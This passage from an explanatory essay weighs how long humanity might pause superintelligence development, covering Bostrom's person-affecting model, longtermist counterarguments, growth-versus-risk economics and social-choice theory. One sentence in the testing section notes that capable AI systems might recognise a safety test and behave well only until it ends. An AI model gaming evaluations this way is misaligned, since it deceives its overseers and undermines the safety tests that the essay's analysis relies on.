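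Changes in ordinary death rates also affect how long the pause should be. If systems close to AGI made wars or engineered pandemics more likely, waiting would be more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. Better medicine would make a longer pause worthwhile. In the scenario above, if people's yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. An improvement could justify a longer pause even before it arrived, as long as people could foresee it. If people knew that a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at a lower risk of dying than a ten-year wait carries today.

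### Letting tests decide

A fixed date makes little sense if researchers can learn how dangerous a system is. In the last version of the model, nobody knows the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. The risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, with an average of 50 per cent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has reduced its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent risk has a 30 per cent chance of failing a test.

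A single test at the original risk levels would lower the average risk estimate from 50 to about 20 per cent if the system passed, and raise it to about 80 per cent if it failed. After that, tests mostly separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, and can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk.

The best plan is then to launch soon after the system passes enough tests, and to keep working after failures, rather than to set a launch date in advance. In most of Bostrom's scenarios the average delay is short but greater than zero. Testing improves the expected result, sometimes by bringing a safe launch forward and sometimes by postponing a dangerous one.

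The benefit depends on decision-makers acting on bad results, as Bostrom stresses. It also depends on the tests being accurate. The model doesn't account for capable AI systems, which can recognise a test and might behave well only until it is over.

### Objections about who counts

A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, but readers of the forum post objected that a failed launch would also kill people who had not agreed to it and prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Some compared the calculation to the reasoning of someone willing to kill others to live longer. One of them added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. That objection is strong against the comparison between launching now and never launching, since under that comparison a 4 per cent chance of living 1,400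 years would have been enough to justify the gamble.

Bostrom replied that he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethical position, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He had planned to analyse the timing for future generations too, but set it aside because the paper was already long.

Omitting future generations changes the answer considerably. One reader recalculated the waits for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's original model gives a wait of eight months and a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent. The reader found no scenario in which people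 should launch immediately.

Another reader started from a footnote in which Bostrom explains that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The first test therefore gives the same score to a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and to one that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The first launch is worse for anyone who cares about humanity continuing, because it may leave no survivors, although most people would find the second appalling.

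Bostrom answered that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing a technology to advance, even when the expected numbers match. The second launch would also produce extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors. Both are good reasons to reject a simple comparison of averages, and they also apply to his own results.

People alive today may also want things besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, such as for their children to outlive them or for the world not to end. Bostrom expects the effects of concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because old people may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier launch for their parents' sake. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

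In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, but Bostrom's model doesn't use people's stated preferences either. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom told another critic that studying a trade-off doesn't settle who should decide, just as a patient can use a doctor's calculations and still make the final choice.

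### Objections about longer lives

Bostrom admitted that he chose a lifespan of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. A longer one would change the waiting rule very little, although a reader suspected that a million years would have produced an immediate launch in nearly every case. With k = 0.1 and an initial risk of 50 per cent, even an unlimited lifespan shortens the wait only from 9.5 years to 9.2. A much shorter lifespan has a larger effect, since the best wait would be about 20 years if success meant 60 years of life.

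The figures also assume that everyone gets the treatment. One reader wondered whether only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. If a tenth of humanity benefited and everyone else still had 40 years, the threshold for launching now instead of never would be 77 per cent. If only one person in a hundred benefited, it would be 25 per cent. Bostrom's paper discusses how the best date varies with age and wealth, but leaves aside most questions about who would benefit.

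Other readers asked why people should need superintelligence to live longer. Medical research might slow ageing without it, and cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperatures, might let people wait for a cure after death. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a slower approach to AI. But he thinks research on ageing has advanced slowly, and few people have signed up for cryonics even though current methods might already work. AI short of superintelligence could speed up medical research, which he sees as another reason to pause late.

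He models what would happen if death rates fell but doesn't estimate how likely that is. One critic found the omission strange in a paper that covers safety progress in such detail. The gap is important because a good chance of longer lives without superintelligence would weaken the comparison with an untreated heart patient.

Death may not be the worst outcome, either. If a few people controlled a superintelligence, they could use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a failure were as bad as a 1,400-year life is good, the threshold for launching now instead of never would fall from 97 to about 49 per cent. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of building one.

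### Fears about how people will use the paper

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as merely the results of a calculation. A forum critic expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it.

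Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said that much of his other work has the same problem. He thinks he would lose whatever value his writing has if he tried much harder to control its message. The critics have a point about the wording, since his conclusion calls surgery the appropriate comparison without repeating that the comparison applies to people now alive.

Häggström was especially worried that the paper would encourage Amodei to race ahead. Amodei has since publicly called for slower development, so that fear has not come true so far.

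### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom's best dates assume that somebody can simply choose when to launch. In practice, an attempt to pause could have effects that nobody wanted. He lists the following possibilities:

- The pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause later.
- Poor regulation adds paperwork and slows useful applications without reducing the serious risks.
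- Development continues in secret, or moves to less careful developers and less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security shifts AI work to the military, where there is less public oversight.
- Nobody heeds the call for a pause, no disaster follows, and the people who gave the warning lose credibility.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and intensifies international competition.
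- Countries sign an agreement and then cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- A recession and lower hopes for the future make people fight over limited resources.
- The world spends longer exposed to existing AI systems and to other dangers that better AI could reduce.
- Governments build a strong system of enforcement, and society becomes more totalitarian.
- The pause creates an overhang of compute and better algorithms.
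- Some campaigners become violent, and opinion becomes too polarised for careful policy.
- AI companies and their supporters unite against the campaign and push safety researchers aside.
- A short pause becomes permanent, either openly or through repeated extensions.

A pause could be extended repeatedly even if everyone intended to resume. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. The people in charge might also always be healthy and middle-aged, with decades left to live and good personal reasons to wait. By the time they were old, others with the same reasons would have replaced them.

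One forum reader objected that many of these describe a failed pause. The reader argued that a successful pause would stop secret projects and research on better algorithms, and would end only when people agreed that it was safe to continue or chose to accept the risk. The reader also noted that governments already control nuclear material without global totalitarianism. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the list as proof that pausing is a mistake. But governments can only choose to attempt a pause, so they need to know how likely each failure is. Bostrom gives no probabilities. He accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could help, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

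He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium could last longer but increases the danger of bureaucracy and military control. A strict worldwide ban could avoid a military exemption, but it would be the most likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere else.

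If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when they became able to build dangerous systems, neither could pause alone without falling behind. For that case, Bostrom suggests that both countries suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

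## Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's 2026 model gives no weight to people born in the future. The impersonal view, by contrast, counts all the lives an outcome contains, including those of people who may never be born. More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom worked out what that view implies about delay and reached a very different answer from the 2026 model's.

### Why a small cut in risk can outweigh a long delay

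Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, imagined people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it contains about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every century of delay would mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion for each second of delay. The loss would be far larger if computers could run human minds.

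Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk should take priority over acceleration, because a delay loses a small part of the future while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If the future would last a billion years at a constant value, removing one percentage point of existential risk is worth as much as ten million years, and a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one chance in a billion. If only people now alive count, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by about three quarters of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

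On this view, the pace of technology matters almost entirely through its effect on risk. The argument would count against a delay that raised total risk even slightly, and a pause that became permanent could lose almost all the value at stake.

Bostrom's 2026 waiting rule changes accordingly. Ordinary deaths during the wait no longer decide the matter, because later generations will replace the people who die. What counts is h, the yearly chance that some other existential catastrophe happens first. The best time to launch superintelligence is when the launch risk has fallen to:

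p = h / (k + h)

As before, k is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk. With k = 0.1, an initial risk of 50 per cent and a background danger of 0.1 per cent a year, the rule is to wait 39 years, until the launch risk is 1 per cent. For people now alive, the best wait was 9.5 years and the risk at launch was 19 per cent. The longer wait raises humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from about 80 to 95 per cent. If the background danger were 1 per cent a year, the best wait would be 17 years.

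These results assume that a year of happiness matters equally whenever it occurs. With a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless future at today's quality of life is worth only 100 years of the present. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since later people will probably be richer and need it less, but those reasons don't apply to welfare itself. Most moral philosophers reject discounting welfare merely because it comes later.

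Another worry is that enormous payoffs let tiny probabilities decide everything. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) address this worry and argue that the case for putting the far future first doesn't require total utilitarianism. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change in risk, or even tell whether a given delay would raise or lower the risk by that much. The calculation shows how much weight risk should get, but someone still has to estimate how a delay would change the risk.

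### Reaching each stage sooner, or raising the whole curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the future as a curve. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve at each moment is the value of everything happening then. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future.

Ord uses this picture to separate changes that are easy to confuse. An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so people reach every stage sooner. An enhancement raises the whole curve by some percentage. Suppose the future lasts five centuries, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units in turn, and any further centuries would be worth 5 units each.

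| Change | Value of each century | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Everything a century sooner, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 19 |
| Everything a century sooner, including the end | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |
| Everything a century later, same end date | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 |
| Everything a century later, including the end | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 16 |
| Every century 20 per cent better | 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8, 6 | 18 |

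If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by a century replaces a century at today's value with one at the final value. For a small advancement of length δt, the benefit is roughly (final value − present value) × δt. If progress also brings the end forward by the same amount, people lose a century at today's value without gaining another, so the change is −(present value) × δt. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

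Progress doesn't change when an asteroid or the death of the sun would end humanity, but faster progress could bring nuclear war, exhausted resources or a lethal invention sooner. Ord doesn't claim to know which kind of ending is more likely. He says historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives, but not that faster progress would be good, because their evidence doesn't show whether progress also shortens the future. Economic models often leave this problem out by assuming that growth continues forever.

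The argument concerns a uniform shift in all kinds of progress. It is compatible with differential technological development and doesn't show that stagnation would be better than progress. But if advancing everything would be bad while advancing vaccines would be good, then advancing some other kinds of progress is probably worse than average.

If humanity lasted a million years, an enhancement would improve every one of those years, while a one-year advancement would gain only the difference in value between one final year and one present year. Reducing existential risk works like an enhancement. For example, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent increases the expected value of the entire future by 1.25 per cent. If value stays high for most of a million-year future, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival.

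Ord also considers a permanent speed-up, in which society achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and so on for ever. He suspects that many apparent speed-ups only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. Farming, for instance, began independently in at least five parts of the world. Likewise, if people would have found AI's cures ten years later without it, the benefit is ten years of better health, however long humanity survives.

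### How much risk greater wealth can justify

Ord's curve does not specify how much better life becomes as people get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) shows that the acceptable risk depends heavily on this.

In Jones's simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Americans value an extra year of life at around $250,000, about six times average yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. They should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches the yearly growth divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10.

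A utility function describes how much welfare people get from a given level of consumption. Jones uses γ to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. The multiple then reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction.

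When γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit. On Jones's figures, an average American is already at 6 out of a maximum of 7, so even infinite wealth would raise their welfare by only a sixth. The best plan is to use the AI for four and a half years, become 57 per cent richer, and accept a total risk of 4 per cent. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the threshold is 5, which people have already passed, so they should not use the AI at all, whichever value γ has.

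Jones's richer model has a single decision to adopt AI, and all the risk comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, growth rises to 10 per cent or wealth immediately becomes infinite. In some versions, AI also doubles life expectancy. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
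|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make much more difference than wealth when γ is 2 or 3, because each extra century of life loses value more slowly than each extra million dollars.

Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only infinite wealth and γ is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, as Bostrom's argument would suggest. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer and, in this model, a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster forever. Jones checks the result with a stable number of births. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and a utilitarian would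 accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction to achieve it.

These thresholds compare adopting AI with never adopting it, much like Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching. If people could adopt AI safely 30 years later, later generations would still get the longer lives, and taking the risk now would gain only 30 extra years of those benefits. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses. After fixing an error in the code in August 2025, he found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

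### When faster growth lowers total risk

In Jones's model, a society that never adopts AI faces no existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead assume the world is already in danger, so faster progress can lower total risk by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology.

Stopping would hold the hazard where it is. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. But speed helps only if the hazard eventually falls far enough. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

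Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard rate to rise while society is poor and spends little on safety, then fall as people get richer and spend more. γ must be above 1 for the rate to fall fast enough to make long-term survival possible. The same condition makes people in Jones's model cautious.

In one simulation, γ is 1.5, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in roughly 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If all technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip a decade of danger. This is an enormous benefit on Bostrom's reckoning, but a slight increase in danger from the jump itself would cancel it.

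The paper treats that possibility separately, as step hazard. If doubling the speed of progress more than doubles the danger per year, going faster raises total risk. Good safety policy can strengthen the case for going faster when one measure covers many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new viruses does. It helps less when every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

In another of the paper's examples, the protection that policy provides improves over time, and faster technology doesn't speed this up. Humanity may then survive if technology advances slowly enough, but it has no chance in the long run if technology advances too fast. Someone who thinks that treaties, inspectors and public understanding of AI need a certain number of years has a reason to pace AI, even if technological progress usually makes the world safer.

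Other critics doubt that wealth will bring safety. *Summary: High risk, low reward* covers the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that consumption drives the danger in the original 2020 model, while the worst real dangers come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer version, in which technology itself raises the hazard, answers this objection. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger, people may never make the safety effort that the model predicts.

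The model also assumes a single planner who balances consumption against safety, but companies and countries in a prisoner's dilemma don't behave that way. The case for faster growth in general is therefore stronger than the case for a faster AI race.

### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Matt Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, applies the same trade-off to biology. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. But faster science could also enable small groups to engineer deadly viruses sooner.

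If extinction is impossible, the benefits of science far outweigh the harm. Science would have to cause extra deaths each year equal to about 0.15 per cent of the population before the harm outweighed the benefits, and forecasts are well below that. Clancy takes the forecasts from a tournament with 170 participants, half of them specialists and half superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting shorter-term events. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 4 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the specialists' median was about 10 per cent.

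The specialists and superforecasters disagreed far more about the worst case, extinction. By Clancy's calculation, the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the specialists' figures make it better not to accelerate science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Scaling that threshold in proportion to the superforecasters' lower risk raises it to 14,000 years or more.

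Someone who applies a 1 per cent discount rate values an endless future at 100 years of the present, which is right at the specialists' threshold. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for a million years is far beyond both the specialists' and the superforecasters' thresholds. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but even their low estimates may not settle the question in favour of speed for people who give full weight to future generations.

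The order in which technologies arrive matters here too. Clancy describes a possible future in which AI eventually provides a defence against engineered viruses. If a charity speeds up academic biology but not AI, terrorists may get these viruses before anyone has the defence. He leaves the dangers of AI itself out of the model, partly because companies drive AI progress and the grants he studies mostly affect universities.

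### How good the surviving future would be

A long future could still be a poor one. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the value of the future depends on the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. Ord's framework has the same structure, since reducing risk and raising the curve both multiply the value of everything that follows.

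Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival, and a typical surviving future would be 20 per cent as good as the best one people could achieve (both figures are invented). The expected value is then 16 per cent of the best possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 20 per cent, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. MacAskill thinks the quality of the future is the more neglected factor. A rich and peaceful society might still miss most of the value it could achieve through one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds that can suffer.

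Later generations could correct many mistakes, so an improvement made today may not make a lasting difference. It is more likely to do so if it comes just before a decision that nobody can reverse. MacAskill's examples include institutions that AI systems enforce indefinitely and the rules for settling space. If such decisions arrive with superintelligence, the pace of AI determines how much time people have to prepare for them.

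History gives reasons both to wait and to worry about waiting. If a technology that could make laws permanent had arrived in 1800, it might have preserved slavery. Waiting a century would have given abolitionists time to win in most of the world. But if the technology had been about to arrive in Germany in 1928, a ten-year delay would have given the Nazis control of it. A pause improves the later decision only if the people making it become wiser, better informed or more representative in the meantime. A pause could also make things worse by creating a worldwide enforcement body that nobody can remove.

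MacAskill's argument therefore supports slowing down before irreversible decisions more clearly than it supports slowing AI as a whole. Postponing the decisions would bring some of the same benefit. Governments could, for example, agree that early rules for space expire after 20 years.

### A change of pace changes who is born

Each person develops from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, a different person would have been born. A change in the pace of AI would alter where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, almost nobody alive would have existed if AI had developed at a different speed.

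This creates what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a society that uses up its resources to live better for two centuries, after which the quality of life is much lower than it would have been. The people who live then still have lives worth living, and the policy did not make them worse off, because they would not have existed without it. Yet most people think the society did something wrong.

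Both sides of the AI dispute face the problem. Whether reckless development leaves the people of 2200 in a damaged world or an overcautious pause leaves them without cures, they owe their existence to the choice that was made. People already alive or conceived can object to either choice.

Parfit's response was to compare outcomes without asking whether any particular person is worse off. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome where people have a lower quality of life is worse. This principle explains why the wasteful policy is bad, but it doesn't cover choices that change how many people exist. Adding up everyone's welfare does cover them, but it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than billions of very happy people.

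Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman argue that an action can harm people without making them worse off than they would have been. On their view, leaving someone with a painful illness is a harm even if that person would otherwise never have existed. This view applies easily to a future full of pollution or dangerous machines, but it is harder to apply to one that is merely less prosperous. It may also imply that parents harm every child they have, since every life contains some pain.

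Some philosophers argue that people wrong their descendants by creating conditions in which nobody can respect those descendants' basic rights. David Boonin accepts the conclusion that others try to avoid. He argues that the choice isn't wrong if the later people have lives worth living and nobody else is harmed.

Explanations based on harm or rights give reasons to protect whoever turns out to exist. They don't imply that extinction is bad because it prevents future lives, since people who never exist suffer no illness and have no rights to violate. Counting the absence of those lives as a loss requires something like the impersonal view.

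### The person-affecting reply

Supporters of a person-affecting view reject Bostrom's starting point because they want to make people happy but see no duty to create happy people. On their view, the 10²³ people who could live in the Virgo Supercluster lose nothing if they never exist, because nobody is there to suffer a loss. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it kills.

Bostrom considered this reply in 2003. If people then alive had no chance of living to see the benefits of advanced technology, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life on average. He put that loss in the same range as poverty and disease, very important but not overriding. If they had even a 1 per cent chance of living for an extremely long time, they would also have a strong interest in technology arriving before they died. They would then have to balance speed against safety, and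 he tries to calculate that balance in his 2026 model.

A view that counts only particular people has difficulties of its own. Most people believe it would be wrong to create someone whose whole life was agony. If a possible person's misery counts against creating them, supporters of the view have to explain why happiness doesn't count in favour. The view also gives almost no guidance about the world of 2200, because changing the pace of technology changes who is born.

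Someone unsure which view is right might compromise by giving future people a small weight, but there could be so many of them that the conclusions would be nearly the same as under the impersonal view. Suppose the population stays at its present size for a billion years, which means about 10¹⁷ more lives, and each counts for a thousandth as much as a life today. A year's delay that led to 62 million deaths would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of extinction by less than one in a million. Keeping present people's interests from being overwhelmed would require a cap on what they give up, such as the forum reader's limit of 10 per cent of life expectancy.

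## Ranking futures by how most people fare

Faster AI development might cure one person's cancer and put another out of work. People who agree about every such effect can still disagree about which future is better, because they combine the gains and losses differently. They can disagree even if exactly the same people exist in every future, so we can set unborn people aside for now.

### Three meanings of "better for most people"

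"Better for most people" can mean that more people gain than lose, that the typical person is better off, or that total welfare is higher. Suppose a society consists of five groups of equal size, and a number measures how well each group's members live. With invented figures, three possible futures might look like this:

| Future | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Total | Median | Worst-off group |
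|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 23 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 14 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 27 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total because group 1 does so well. A has the highest median, the welfare of the middle group when all five are ranked from worst off to best off. B is best for whichever group is worst off.

Majority voting produces no winner. If each group votes for the future in which it would live better, the results are:

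- **A against B:** Groups 1, 2 and 3 would get 6 instead of 5, so they vote for A. Groups 4 and 5 vote for B, and A wins by three to two.
- **B against C:** Only group 1 does better in C, so B wins by four to one.
- **C against A:** Group 1 would get 14 instead of 6, group 4 would get 3 instead of 1, and group 5 would get 2 instead of 1. Groups 2 and 3 vote for A, and C wins by three to two.

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every option loses to another. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Each group ranks the options consistently, and the inconsistency appears only in the combined vote.

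In a cycle, whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result. If the groups vote on A and B first and then compare the winner with C, C wins. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. A parliament choosing among a ban, pacing and acceleration could have the same problem.

### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule would do better. He wanted a rule that turns each person's ranking of the options into one ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he set:

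1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always produces a full ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.
5. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second. Anyone who wants a ranking must drop at least one condition, and dropping some is worse than dropping others.

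Condition 1 is unnecessary if people's preferences are similar enough. Suppose everyone cares only about speed, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite speed. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of such voters never produce a cycle, and that the median voter's favourite beats every other option. But the options in the AI dispute differ in more than speed. Someone who distrusts the leading companies might most want a ban, yet prefer open competition to pacing under those companies' control. With enough voters like that, cycles can occur.

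Borda counting violates condition 5. Each group gives three points to its favourite future, two to the next and one to the last. B gets 11 points, A gets 10 and C gets 9. Now suppose groups 2 and 3, who like A best, pretend to prefer C to B. A still has 10 points but B falls to 9, so A now beats B even though no group has changed its ranking of A against B. The pretence would backfire, because C, the future groups 2 and 3 like least, would win with 11 points.

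Relaxing condition 2 would let society rank A level with B and B level with C, but still put A above C. This helps less than one might hope, because Allan Gibbard showed that such rules, if they keep Arrow's other conditions, give every member of some group a veto. If every government had such a veto, any one could stop the world from ranking a slowdown above the present pace.

Other ways around Arrow's theorem use more information than rankings contain. People could grade each future as good, acceptable or bad, and society could rank futures by their median grade. This method satisfies versions of all five conditions adapted to grades, but it requires people to mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable". Arrow recognised late in life that his theorem doesn't cover grading.

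*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that the most promising solution is to measure welfare in a way that allows comparisons between people. Rankings leave out facts that matter to almost everyone. If Peter is rich and Paul is poor, Paul favours taking some of Peter's money and Peter opposes it. If Paul is the rich one, he may still want Peter's money, and Peter will still object. The two men's rankings are the same in both cases, but most people would judge the cases very differently.

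### Adding up welfare, with or without priority for the worse off

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the welfare of every individual into one ranking of outcomes. In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler compares several of these rules.

A utilitarian function scores a future by adding up everyone's welfare. Moving a unit of welfare from a happy person to a miserable one leaves the score unchanged.

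Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian function converts each *w* into *g*(*w*), where *g* rises more and more slowly as welfare increases, and then adds up the results. The square root and the logarithm are examples of *g*. If *g* is the square root, raising someone's welfare from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone else's from 4 to 9.

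Bostrom separates two reasons for giving 100 dollars to a poor person instead of a rich one. The first is that the poor person will usually benefit more from the money. The second is the prioritarian's reason, which applies even if both would benefit equally: the poor person is worse off overall.

A maximin function ranks futures by the welfare of whoever is worst off. Adler discusses a refinement called leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person, and so on upwards. The rules rank the three futures as follows:

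| Rule | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (total) | 20 | 23 | 27 | C |
| Prioritarian with square roots | 9.3 | 10.7 | 10.9 | C |
| Prioritarian with logarithms | 5.4 | 7.5 | 7.2 | B |
| Maximin | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |

Two prioritarians can therefore disagree about B and C because one gives more priority to the worse off than the other.

Suppose a tax in future C lowers group 1 from 14 to 10 and helps group 5, which starts at 2, though some of the benefit may be lost in the transfer. A utilitarian approves only if group 5 gains more than 4. A prioritarian who uses square roots to weight well-being requires a gain of about 2, and one who uses logarithms requires about 0.8. Under leximin, even a thousandth of a unit is enough. Adler rejects leximin for this reason and prefers prioritarianism, which lets a decision-maker balance equality against total welfare, although someone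 must still choose the weighting curve.

### Choosing without knowing one's own place

According to two famous arguments, we should choose the society people would prefer if they didn't know who they would be in it. Someone who might turn out to be an 85-year-old patient, a healthy student or the owner of an AI company has no reason to favour any of them.

The economist John Harsanyi assumed that this person had an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that a rational person would choose the future with the highest average welfare, which for a fixed population is also the one with the highest total. In the example, the average is 4 in A, 4.6 in B and 5.4 in C, so this person would choose C.

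In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people behind a "veil of ignorance" would not know the probabilities and would be choosing the basic institutions for their whole lives, with no second chance. He thought they would therefore protect themselves against the worst position, which favors B. His principle concerns goods such as income and opportunity and applies only after everyone has equal basic liberties, so he would not have ranked futures by a single welfare number.

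Harsanyi replied that maximin is a poor guide to risk. It would require someone with a tedious job in New York to refuse a much better one in Chicago, because the plane there might crash. Maximin is also of little help in choosing when to launch superintelligence. Whatever the launch date, some people will die in infancy or in great pain, so the worst-off person fares about equally badly.

Harsanyi's argument has a gap too. A person behind the veil may be cautious and prefer a guaranteed 4 to an even chance of 1 or 8. Such a person would apply a curve like the prioritarian's before averaging, and could choose B. In a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, John Roemer argues that Harsanyi's impartial observer is not a utilitarian.

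### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

Economists often use a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain could compensate everyone who loses and still be better off. Moving from B to C passes if we assume that people can transfer welfare as they transfer money. Group 1 gains 9, and the other four groups lose a total of 5. If group 1 compensated them, it would end up with 9, up from 5, and nobody would have lost.

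The test's main flaw is that it doesn't require the winners to pay the losers. Without compensation, the move still passes even though four groups out of five are worse off. A company could use the same reasoning to defend an AI boom that puts millions of people out of work, by pointing to profits it never shares with them.

Traditional cost-benefit analysis builds on this test. It adds up how much money each person would pay for a policy, or would need as compensation for it. A billionaire might pay a million dollars to have a treatment a year sooner, while a farm worker who needs it more could afford only a hundred. In *Well-Being and Equity*, Adler accepts cost-benefit analysis as a rough guide to overall welfare but criticises it for ignoring who receives that welfare.

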